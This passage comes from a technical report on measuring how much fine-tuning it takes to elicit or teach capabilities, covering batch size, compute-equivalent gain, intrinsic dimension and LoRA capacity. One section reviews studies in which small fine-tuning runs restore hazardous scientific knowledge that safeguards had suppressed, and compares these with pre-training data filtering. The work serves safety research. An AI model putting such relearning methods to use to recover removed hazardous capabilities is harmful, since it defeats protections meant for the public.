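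Larger batches save steps only up to a point. The gradient from a few examples is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, so each step makes more progress, but once the noise is small, further examples add mostly computation. The critical batch size, B_crit, marks the changeover. In the model from *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), the number of steps S that a run with batch size B needs to reach a given loss is

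S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

where S_min is the number that even an enormous batch would need. Suppose S_min is 1,000 and B_crit is a million tokens. A run with batches of 100,000 tokens takes 11,000 steps and 1.1 billion tokens. With batches of 10 million, it takes 1,100 steps and 11 billion tokens. Both runs end at the same loss, but the run with a tenth of the steps uses ten times the data.

Measured critical batch sizes in that study ranged from 20 to over 10 million across tasks. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical size also changes during training. It starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off, in models of both 1 and 7 billion parameters. Increasing the batch size during training let the smaller model reach a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps.

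For pre-training, the critical batch size seems to depend mainly on how much text the network trains on. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a fitted formula, B_crit = 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the total number of training tokens. It gives about 390,000 tokens per batch for a run of one billion tokens, and about 4.1 million for a run of 152 billion. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so a step count may carry over reasonably well between small and large networks if the batch, learning rate and target are the same. The formula may not hold for short fine-tuning runs.

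### Relearning a missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues kept these settings fixed and varied the networks instead. They also controlled what each network was pre-trained on, which is rare because pre-training is expensive. They pre-trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered text. For others, they first removed documents about a hazardous scientific subject. The strict filter used a list of keywords and removed 8 to 9% of all documents. A milder version added a classifier that let some of the flagged documents back in. To keep the amount of training equal, they repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models.

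They also trained other models on everything and then added a safeguard, which was extra training meant to scramble how the network processes text about the subject. These models had learned the subject before the safeguard suppressed that knowledge, whereas the filtered models had mostly never learned it.

The test used four-option multiple-choice questions on harmless background knowledge of the subject, so random guessing would score 25%. One format presented all four answers together, while the other had the model rate each answer separately, which made it harder to guess by comparing them.

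| Model | Answers shown together | Answers rated separately | Average on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The safeguarded models scored about as low as the filtered ones, slightly lower in the first format and slightly higher in the second. These scores alone could not distinguish models that lacked the knowledge from models that had it but did not reveal it in their answers.

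After a small amount of further training on text about the subject, the safeguarded models returned to the unfiltered model's level. The filtered models also improved, but they still scored below the unfiltered model when the run ended, after two passes through the documents and 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as more than ten times as resistant as the safeguarded ones.

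Another experiment used unrelated encyclopedia articles for the fine-tuning. The safeguard failed quickly here too, while the filtered models' scores on the subject didn't change. This is stronger evidence than any step count. Articles that don't cover a subject cannot teach it, so a model that becomes good at the subject after training on them must have had the knowledge already.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less used to the style of the questions, since the filters might have removed similar quizzes. They trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, excluding any that touched on the subject. Both gained about two points, so the gap remained.

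When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. They could still read about the subject and draw conclusions, but they lacked the facts. The effort therefore looks very different when measured by prompt length instead of training tokens. A short passage gave the models what 305 million tokens of training had not fully supplied, though only for one question at a time.

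"Absent by construction" is also a slight overstatement. With the answers shown together, the filtered models scored 9 or 10 points above chance. That margin may come partly from good guessing, partly from neighbouring fields of science, and partly from documents the filters missed.

### What teaching costs in steps and tokens

The experiment doesn't show how much training it takes to teach the subject, because the filtered models never reached the target. Their failure doesn't establish a minimum either, since O'Brien and colleagues think other methods would probably work better than theirs. In EleutherAI's accompanying post, *Deep Ignorance*, they add that they don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data.

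O'Brien and colleagues used text that was about as relevant as possible, because the test questions came from the same body of scientific papers. Even so, their models learned from it much less efficiently than Raghavendra and colleagues' model learned from the hundred news questions, which were the same questions it later had to answer. O'Brien and colleagues' models read long documents instead, and had to pick up a large body of knowledge that the questions only sampled. The amount of training needed therefore depends on how much knowledge is missing and how directly the training data matches the test.

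In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller experiment in which the filtered models did catch up. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried several ways to remove biology. Then they fine-tuned the models on biology text until the models predicted it as well as an ordinary model did.

| How biology was removed | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
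|---|---|
| Training on it, then suppressing it by further fine-tuning | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment articles as well | 92 million |
| Confining it to certain parameters during training, then setting them to zero | 92 million |

Matching the ordinary model's knowledge of biology took 85 million tokens of text when biology had been left out of pre-training and 13 million when it had been suppressed. The difference, about sevenfold, is clear but not enormous. Without the 85 million figure for comparison, no one could have inferred from the 13 million that the suppressed knowledge was still there.

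The model in the last row did train on biology, but Shilov and colleagues' method directed what it learned from articles labelled as biology into a reserved part of the network, which they then erased. Relearning took as long as if the model had never read the articles. The difficulty of restoring knowledge therefore depends on what remains in the weights, which may differ from what the model once read.

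*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) creates intermediate cases. It starts with a model whose capability has been suppressed, damages its weights by a chosen amount, and trains the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. More damage means that this training takes more compute and that the capability is harder to restore afterwards. For a language that the researchers wanted removed, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to the damage. Because the damage can be adjusted gradually, there is no natural number of steps at which elicitation ends and teaching begins.

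These results are also mostly about factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxicity, and found that the filtering did not reliably make them harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which require no special knowledge.

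### Compute-equivalent gain

Compute can put a fine-tuning run, a prompt and a longer pre-training run on one scale. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used it to compare "post-training enhancements", by which they meant any technique that improves a model after its initial training. They defined the compute-equivalent gain by a four-step procedure:

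1. Train a model with compute C, as efficiently as possible, and measure its score p.
2. Apply the enhancement and measure the new score p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which a model of the same family would reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

If an enhanced model matches an ordinary one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so they could often only give a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20.

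Most of the gains were above 5, and many were above 20. The one-time compute required was typically below 1% of the original training compute.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | 0.31% | the same |
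| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | the same |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 | 0.1% | the same |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training that checker on feedback about each step | about 8 | 0.001% | the same |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
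| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |

These 2023 estimates are for models of the GPT-3 generation, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single one. They calculated each gain for the model size used in the original study. Step-by-step reasoning typically helps larger models more, so its gain would probably differ at another size.

A large gain from little compute does not prove that the network had a latent capability. Toolformer's calculator does arithmetic that the network cannot do reliably by itself. InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 partly reflects how little ordinary pre-training helps with following instructions. If more web text barely raises the score, any method that does raise it will look equivalent to a vast amount of web text.

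Researchers have since used a similar conversion for missing knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares removing whole documents on a subject with removing only the relevant tokens within them. For the largest models in the study, removing documents lowered performance on the subject by the same amount as a 30-fold cut in training compute. Removing tokens was equivalent to a cut of more than 7,000-fold. Both figures grew with the scale of training. They are comparisons with ordinary pre-training, so they don't measure the compute needed to restore the subject. Fine-tuning on the missing text takes much less compute.

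### Compute as a share of pre-training

Dividing by pre-training compute cancels the number of parameters, as in the example of the two Llama models. It can also cancel overhead. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32 operations per parameter per token in pre-training, rather than the usual 6, mainly because their software repeated some calculations to save memory. If fine-tuning has the same overhead, the overhead cancels, and their relearning run is 0.055% of pre-training in both compute and tokens.

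That share is smaller than the 0.31% for InstructGPT. But people usually describe instruction training as mainly eliciting what a model can already do, whereas the model had not fully learned one subject by the end of the relearning run. So a smaller share of compute doesn't mean that a change was closer to elicitation, even after correcting for the size of the network.

The share also depends on how long pre-training lasted. Efficient training, which the compute-equivalent gain assumes, uses very roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often train small models for much longer, because the extra training improves a model that still takes little compute to run. O'Brien and colleagues' models were trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on nearly 1,900. The same 305 million tokens of fine-tuning would be 0.002% of Llama's pre-training, a share 27 times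 smaller than for O'Brien and colleagues' models, which are about the same size.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because the network has to generate its attempts before it can train on them. Generation takes about 2 operations per parameter per token and training takes about 6, so counting only training leaves out about a quarter of the total, or more if the algorithm discards attempts. Generation takes up a larger share of the time than of the operations, since a network generates tokens one after another but can process a finished text all at once. A count of training operations would therefore much understate the effort that went into the one-problem experiment, with its two million attempts.

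The pre-training compute is often unknown because companies rarely publish it for their strongest models. Outsiders have to estimate it, and any error in the estimate carries over into the share. It can also be unclear which compute to count. If a small model learned from a large model's written answers, its own pre-training compute leaves out the compute used to train the large model.

### Nine dollars

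Money is the only unit here that can cover data, labour and computing in one figure. Wang, Asilis and colleagues report that they trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason well about mathematics for $9, using two graphics processors (GPUs) at about $1 per hour each. Their best model averaged 50.6% on six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 41.6% for a model that others had made by training every weight, from the same starting point and on the same data.

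The $9 covers $8 to train the best version and $1 to test it. That is enough only if one already knows which dataset to use and when to stop, which for the best version was halfway through the data. Training and testing all the saved versions from that run cost $31, and all the experiments together cost $798. The headline figure of a 260-fold saving seems to come from comparing $14, the cost of training all the versions in the best run, with $3,629, the cost of the most expensive rival. The rival trained on the same data cost $42, three times as much as the $14 run.

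Much of the result comes from the starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already trained on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. The $9 covers none of that earlier work. Wang, Asilis and colleagues suggest that their training mostly taught the model to present its reasoning in the rewarded format and left its knowledge unchanged. In one test they rewarded only the format, and the model averaged 50.6% after 850 steps, compared with 49.5% after 500 steps when correct answers also counted. If a model improves this much without any reward for being right, it could probably do most of the reasoning beforehand, which the price alone would not show.

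A price also goes out of date. If GPU rental prices halve, the same run costs about half as much, even though the network needs the same amount of training. Wang, Asilis and colleagues therefore also compared models by FLOP, which they call "more invariant than price".

The cost in dollars may show what makes a missing capability hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues' relearning runs took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost $170 even at $5 per GPU-hour. They point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands, so the number of steps is a weak obstacle. Collecting the data may be a much stronger one. The makers of the datasets and tests used in the study reported spending over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think suitable training text alone might cost tens of thousands of dollars. If so, expert-written text is the scarce resource, and a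 count of steps or FLOP leaves out most of the cost.

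## Intrinsic dimension: how many free parameters fine-tuning needs

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a network, whether or not the task requires changing them all. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of adjustable values with which training can reach a good enough score. Researchers estimate it by training the same network repeatedly, with more adjustable values each time, until it reaches that score.

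### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the method for networks trained from scratch. For a network with D weights, it works as follows:

1. Give the D weights their usual starting values, θ₀, and freeze them.
2. Draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, where d is much smaller than D, and freeze it too.
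3. Train only a list z of d numbers, which all start at zero. At every moment the network's weights are θ = θ₀ + Pz.
4. Repeat with larger values of d until the network reaches 90% of the score that ordinary training of all D weights achieves. The value of d at that point is d90.

Each column of P is a fixed random pattern of changes to the weights, and each trained number sets how strongly one pattern applies. Changing a single number can therefore change every weight in the network, but only in the proportions fixed by its pattern. The d patterns span a random subspace, which is a low-dimensional, randomly oriented slice of all the possible weight settings, and training has to find a solution inside it.

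Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with a list of 1,000 numbers. The first hundred must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on, up to 10 for the last hundred. The list has 1,000 free values but only ten conditions to meet, so one can change a correct list in 990 independent directions and keep it correct. The intrinsic dimension is the remaining 1,000 − 990 = 10. Random-subspace training gives the same result, first succeeding at d = 10.

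The more dimensions the set of solutions has, the fewer numbers need to be trained. Suppose the solutions form a plane in ordinary three-dimensional space. A random line almost certainly crosses it, so one trained number is enough. If the solutions form only a line, a random line almost certainly misses it, so the search needs a random plane, which takes two numbers. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) define the intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. This strict definition fails when the solutions occupy a limited region, such as a ball, because a random plane can miss it. They therefore suggest looser versions that accept near-solutions or a high probability of success, and they note that the 90% threshold has a similar effect.

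Li and colleagues chose the 90% threshold because it gave much steadier measurements than requiring the full score. With the full score, tiny differences in accuracy changed the result a lot, so it varied widely and could come close to D. The table gives some of the 90% measurements.

| Task | Type of network | Weights | d90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
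| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Digits with the pixels shuffled | Convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| Digits with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Small photographs | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Balancing a pendulum | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Playing Pong from the screen | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

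For the random labels, d90 refers to accuracy on the training images, since nobody can predict a random label for a new one.

Like every effort figure, d90 is an upper bound. The method picks a subspace at random, without using anything known about the network or the task, so a well-chosen subspace might need fewer dimensions. Training can also fail to find a solution that the subspace contains. The random choice of P seems to matter little, at least on MNIST, where repeated runs gave similar results.

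### Fine-tuning RoBERTa with about 200 numbers

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to pre-trained language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They wanted to know why fine-tuning can safely adjust hundreds of millions of weights using a few thousand examples. The only change to the procedure is that θ₀ holds the pre-trained weights, so the network is the original model when z is zero.

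For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, P would take 1.42 terabytes to store at d = 1,000. To avoid storing such a large matrix, Aghajanyan and colleagues used the Fastfood transform, which produces an approximately random projection from a chain of fast operations: random sign flips, a random shuffle, multiplication by random numbers, and a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions applied twice. The projection can be recreated from a random seed.

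They also made the method aware of the network's layers. In the plain version, the random patterns treat all layers alike. In the layer-aware version, each layer i gets its own trained multiplier λᵢ:

θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ × (Pz)ᵢ

Training can then make large changes to the layers that matter for the task and change the others very little. The m multipliers, one per layer, count towards d, which leaves d − m numbers for z.

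The main comparison covers two sizes each of BERT, a language model from Google, and RoBERTa, which has nearly the same design but was pre-trained for longer on more text. In two of the tasks, the model judges whether two pieces of text mean the same thing. MRPC uses pairs of sentences and has about 3,700 training examples, while QQP uses pairs of questions and has about 363,000.

| Model | Weights (approx.) | MRPC, layer-aware | MRPC, plain | QQP, layer-aware | QQP, plain |
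|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 125 million | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

Training 207 numbers brings RoBERTa-Large to 90% of the score it gets from full fine-tuning on MRPC. The 207 include those that tune the classifier on top of the network, which starts out random. The figures are fairly coarse. Many belong to one series (774, 896, 1,037, 1,200, 1,389, 1,608, 1,861) in which each value is about 16% above the last, which suggests that the search moved in steps of that size. RoBERTa-Base and BERT-Large differ by one step on MRPC.

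Aghajanyan and colleagues then tracked d90 during pre-training. They trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured its d90 on six tasks every 10,000 steps, searching between 100 and 4 million dimensions. The d90 fell steadily, although pre-training never used the data for those tasks. Harder tasks had a higher d90 throughout.

Comparing saved versions of one model is more informative than comparing finished models, because the architecture stays the same. The target was also 90% of the score each version could reach with full fine-tuning, and later versions generally scored higher, so d90 fell while the target rose. The fall may be exaggerated, because the learning rates for d below 10,000 were the ones that had worked best on finished models. Those rates may have suited the early versions badly and made them appear to need more dimensions than they did.

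### Intrinsic dimension as a description length

Anyone who has the pre-trained weights can rebuild a model tuned in this way from d numbers and a random seed. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore interpret d as a description length for the task, given the pre-trained model. About 200 numbers fit in less than a kilobyte. Under this interpretation, pre-training builds a compression scheme for language tasks, and a better pre-trained model allows a shorter description of each new task.

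Li and colleagues had been more cautious. They called d an upper bound on the description length and said they could not tell how loose it was. They also counted free values instead of bits, and the two measures are equivalent only if every value takes the same number of bits.

For RoBERTa-Large the bound looks very loose. At 32 bits each, the 207 tuned numbers take 6,624 bits, while the training set's roughly 3,700 yes-or-no labels take at most about 3,700 bits. Much of the space in the tuned numbers must therefore hold unneeded precision or random effects of the training run.

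Li and colleagues' experiment with random labels gives a rough idea of how much information a trained parameter holds in practice. A random label with ten possible values carries 3.3 bits, and their network needed 3.8 trained parameters to memorise each one, so each parameter held less than one bit. If the same rate applied to RoBERTa-Large, its 207 trained parameters would hold under 200 bits about MRPC. The rate may not apply, since the networks are very different and it varied with the number of labels even on MNIST. But a parameter count is clearly a poor substitute for a bit count, because each parameter could hold anywhere from less than one bit to 32.

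Aghajanyan and colleagues also connect d to how well a tuned model handles new examples. For a model trained in a d-dimensional subspace on m examples, they show that the error on new examples exceeds the error on the training examples by at most an amount of the order of

√(d / m)

The total number of weights does not appear in the bound, which may help to explain why huge models can learn from small datasets. For MRPC, the expression is about 0.24 for RoBERTa-Large and 0.66 for BERT-Base, but these are not usable error rates because the bound leaves out a constant. The bound also covers only models trained inside the subspace. The paper leaves open whether ordinary fine-tuning stays close to such a subspace by itself.

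### What 90% of the score requires

The d90 threshold is 90% of the score from full fine-tuning, which can be much less than 90% of the improvement. About 68% of the sentence pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" scores about 68%. If full fine-tuning scores 90%, roughly what the strongest of these models achieve, the threshold is 81%. That is 13 points above the model that always answers "yes", or 59% of the 22-point improvement from full fine-tuning.

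With B for the score of the best constant answer and F for the full score, the share of the gain that the threshold requires is

(0.9F − B) / (F − B)

The next table applies this to some typical cases.

| Case | B | F | Target score | Share of the gain required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equally common classes, as in MNIST | 10% | 98% | 88.2% | 89% |
| Two equally common answers | 50% | 90% | 81% | 78% |
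| MRPC, strong model | 68% | 90% | 81% | 59% |
| MRPC, weaker model | 68% | 85% | 76.5% | 50% |
| MRPC, very weak model | 68% | 75% | 67.5% | none |

The rule was reasonable for the tasks it came from. Accuracy on MNIST starts near 10%, so 90% of the final score is almost the same as 90% of the gain over guessing. For the reinforcement learning tasks, Li and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the lowest possible was zero, which largely avoids the problem. They made no such adjustment to accuracy, and the rule was later applied to questions with two possible answers, where guessing already scores well.

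The flaw weakens the claim that 207 numbers are nearly enough to learn paraphrase detection. But it doesn't explain why stronger models need fewer numbers. A stronger model has a higher F, so the rule requires it to recover a larger share of the gain, which should raise its d90. The same reasoning applies to the fall in d90 during pre-training. Requiring a fixed share of the gain would probably have made both trends steeper.

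Aghajanyan and colleagues see an advantage in a relative threshold. A small dataset usually lowers the score from full fine-tuning, and therefore the target, so d90 depends less on the amount of data, though it still depends on it. One fine-tuning method trains only a network's bias terms, the constants that each unit adds to its weighted inputs. *BitFit* (2021) reports that, on a question-answering benchmark, this method beat full fine-tuning of BERT-Base when training examples were few and lost to it when there were many. The number of parameters needed to match full fine-tuning therefore rises with the amount of data, partly because full fine-tuning makes better use of it.

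### Training a few weights chosen at random

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* avoids the threshold problem by reporting the gap recovered, which subtracts the starting score. It also trains a random subset of the existing weights and freezes the rest, which is simpler than spreading each trained number over the whole network. This is a special case of Li and colleagues' method in which each column of P has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

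A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits the share of the gap recovered as the number of trained weights increases. Training 10 to 100 weights recovers at most half of the gap, while training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95%. The same pattern holds across task formats, subjects, and model families and sizes, including reasoning models, and when the models get more computation for each answer.

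When the number of weights n spans several orders of magnitude, a common way to write such a curve is

gap recovered = 1 / (1 + (n₅₀ / n)^k)

Here n₅₀ is the number of weights that recovers half the gap, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model recovers half the gap with 100 weights and 95% with 10,000, which fits the reported ranges. Then k is about 0.64. The curve gives about 180 weights for 59% of the gap, the share a strong model must recover to meet the d90 threshold on MRPC, and about 3,100 for 90%, which is 17 times as many. This example illustrates the shape of the curve. It doesn't convert one study's results into the other's, since the models and the trained parameters differ. But it shows how much the choice of threshold may lower a figure like 207.

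The curves of two models cross unless both have the same k. With the same k, the model with the lower n₅₀ needs fewer weights to close any given share of the gap. Curves can cross even if they are logistic at every model size, because both n₅₀ and k can change with size.

It is surprising that training randomly chosen weights works, because a hundred weights scattered over a network of billions would be an odd place to store a new skill. The abstract's simplified explanation is that each trained parameter helps encode how to access knowledge the network already has. The abstract also calls the approach a "potential route" to distinguishing elicitation from teaching.

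### Why a larger model may need fewer parameters

Aghajanyan and colleagues measured d90 on MRPC for many published models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, BART, T5 and XLNet, and found that it was generally lower in models with more weights. Other datasets showed the same trend. Larger models may need less adjustment because they already contain more information relevant to the task, but the trend alone doesn't establish this.

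The published models differ in their pre-training as well as their size. Isolating the effect of size would require pre-training a single design at many sizes in exactly the same way, which Aghajanyan and colleagues call "computationally infeasible". Within the two model families in their table, the effect of size is erratic. From Base to Large, the layer-aware d90 for QQP drops by a factor of 6.7 in BERT but by only a single search step in RoBERTa. On MRPC, the plain method gives BERT-Large a d90 a third higher than BERT-Base's. Changing the pre-training while keeping the size about the same can change d90 more than any of these increases in size. On QQP, RoBERTa-Base's d90 is a ninth of BERT-Base's.

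Even a clean trend with network size would have more than one explanation, because d90 depends on how many weight settings solve the task as well as on what the network has learned. In the three-dimensional example, if the solutions form a line, the search needs two numbers. If a whole plane of other solutions becomes available, it needs only one, even though the task is the same and the network has learned nothing more about it. Araya and colleagues prove that adding solutions never raises the intrinsic dimension. Their result concerns a fixed number of weights, so it doesn't prove that larger networks have a lower intrinsic dimension, but it describes one way this could happen.

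Li and colleagues found direct evidence of this redundancy. They trained 20 fully connected networks on MNIST, with one to five hidden layers and 50 to 400 units in each. The largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, yet d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33, and much of that variation may be noise. Almost every extra weight added another direction in which a solution could move and still solve the task. For networks trained from scratch, then, d90 was nearly comparable across sizes. The fall in pre-trained models must have a further cause, perhaps additional knowledge or an arrangement of the weights that makes more of the random directions useful.

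Pre-training could produce such an arrangement by bringing the starting point close to many solutions. A target looks larger from nearby, so a random line drawn from there is more likely to hit it. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (Radiya-Dixit, 2020) found that fine-tuned copies of BERT do end up close to the pre-trained weights. It also found surprisingly many good solutions among copies made only by setting some of the pre-trained weights to zero. If larger models have more of these solutions nearby, they will need fewer trained numbers than smaller models, even when the smaller models could do the task just as well.

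Architecture alone can also change d90 more than most differences between language models do. To classify half of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, a fully connected network needed about 9,000 dimensions, a simple convolutional network 2,900, and a ResNet, a deeper convolutional design, about 1,000. All three networks started untrained, so prior knowledge cannot explain the ninefold difference. Convolutional networks detect local patterns, which makes them well suited to photographs. When Li and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the MNIST digits, which destroys local patterns, the convolutional network's d90 rose from 290 to 1,400, while the fully connected network's stayed at 750.

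Dividing by the size of the network makes comparisons worse. The 207 numbers are 0.00006% of RoBERTa-Large, and BERT-Base's 1,608 are 0.0015%, so a difference of about 8 times in the count becomes 25 times in the share. Among the 20 MNIST networks, the share fell about 24-fold from the smallest to the largest, while the count hardly changed. The share also depends on which weights are included in the network's size. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) tests a tiny BERT with 4.4 million weights, but freezes the roughly 4 million in the table that turns words into vectors. It reports shares of the remaining 413,314 weights, which would be about ten times smaller as shares of the whole model. Its success rate rises sharply between two of the tested dimensions, as in the earlier work, but it warns against extending results from one small model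 and one task to large language models.

### Four numbers and a pendulum

A small d limits how much information training can have added. RoBERTa-Large's 207 numbers can hold at most 6,624 bits, too few for a large body of facts, such as the scientific subject that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out of their pre-training data. The number of examples or steps doesn't limit how much a fully trainable network can store, so the number of trained parameters is more informative in this respect.

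But a low intrinsic dimension may simply mean that the task is easy. Many useful skills can be learned by training very few numbers. Li and colleagues' pendulum network started from random weights, and training four numbers taught it to solve the balancing task perfectly. Its d90 is lower than that of any language model here. Recognising digits from scratch took 750 numbers, fewer than pre-trained BERT-Base needed for paraphrases.

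One therefore needs to know how many free parameters the same network would have required without the relevant pre-training. The steady fall in RoBERTa-Base's intrinsic dimension provides such a comparison, and shows that pre-training on ordinary text made paraphrase detection much easier to add. Even then, the network may have learned to represent what sentences mean without learning to compare them, in which case it learned to do so during fine-tuning. *Bits That Count* approaches the same question by measuring how much information training puts into the parameters, because the number of parameters only sets an upper limit on that amount.

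## Adapter size: from low-rank adapters to thirteen parameters

Researchers train networks in random subspaces mainly for measurement. In practice, people mostly use LoRA adapters and usually describe them by rank. Rank shows which of two adapters is smaller when both are applied to the same matrices in copies of one network, but comparing ranks across different networks can be badly misleading.

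### Rank and parameter count

At the same rank, a wider network (one with longer internal vectors) gets a bigger adapter, because the two thin matrices have to match its width. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) uses one rank-8 adapter and one extra scaling number at a single place in each of three language models. Together, these have 32,769 parameters in Ouro-1.4B (width 2,048), 65,537 in Qwen3-8B (width 4,096) and 84,481 in Huginn (width 5,280). Most adapters cover every layer, so their size also grows with depth, as it did for the two Llama 3 models.

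Rank also doesn't specify which matrices the adapter covers. The original *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), which the Hugging Face guide follows, compared two adapters of nearly equal size on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A rank-128 adapter covering only the feed-forward matrices, with about 240 million parameters, learned better than a rank-256 adapter covering only the attention matrices, with about 250 million. The parameter count is therefore a better unit than the rank, but two adapters with the same count can still differ in what they can learn.

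In a variant called LoRA-XS, the number of trained parameters doesn't depend on the width of the weight matrix. LoRA-XS freezes the two thin matrices and trains only a small r × r matrix between them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, it trains 64 numbers, compared with 65,536 for ordinary LoRA.

### When an adapter runs out of room

Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab studied when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass over a dataset of instructions and part of a dataset of worked reasoning, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. For each rank they tried a range of learning rates and kept the best. The best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best for full fine-tuning.

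With high ranks, the loss fell along the same curve as in full fine-tuning. With low ranks, it followed that curve at first, but then the adapters learned more slowly, and this happened sooner at lower ranks. Schulman and colleagues conclude that LoRA matches full fine-tuning when the adapter covers all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and has more capacity than it needs to store the information in the data.

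The second condition requires an estimate of how much information a dataset contains. For supervised fine-tuning, Schulman and colleagues use the model's total loss on its first pass through the data, which is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise the data. This loss is about one bit per token for typical text. LIMA's 750,000 tokens would then contain at most about 750,000 bits, and doing well on new requests probably requires far fewer.

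Reinforcement learning supplies far less. An attempt at a problem may run to thousands of tokens, but the model wrote them itself, so they contain no news about what the trainer wants. In the simplest algorithms, each attempt changes the weights by

update = direction × advantage

The direction of the update is the change that would make this attempt more likely. Only the advantage, the reward minus the average for that problem, depends on the reward. If the advantage can take B values, one attempt provides at most log₂ B bits about the reward, or one bit when answers are either right or wrong.

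Schulman and colleagues trained Llama on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 attempts each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama has roughly ten times that many parameters. As expected, rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning on both MATH and GSM8K. They chose Llama because Qwen's pre-training included data that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. They also predict that LoRA could reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger reasoning model, since its 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

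An attempt yields at most one bit, and only when it has an even chance of success. At a success rate of 6.3%, the base model's rate on the wind problem, it yields only 0.34 bits. The total also cannot exceed the information in the answer key. At one bit per attempt, the two million attempts in the one-problem experiment would yield up to two million bits, but the reward depended on a single answer that takes at most a few dozen bits to write down. Schulman and colleagues add that the one-bit limit may apply only to this family of algorithms, since others might learn more from each attempt, for instance by predicting its consequences.

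### Two bits per parameter

To compare these amounts with an adapter's size, we need to know how much information a parameter can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this by training networks from scratch on invented biographies. Because they drew every fact at random from a known list, they could calculate exactly how much information the text contained. A person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer come to about 47 bits. They worked out how many bits a trained network must hold to recall the facts as accurately as it did, and divided by the number of parameters.

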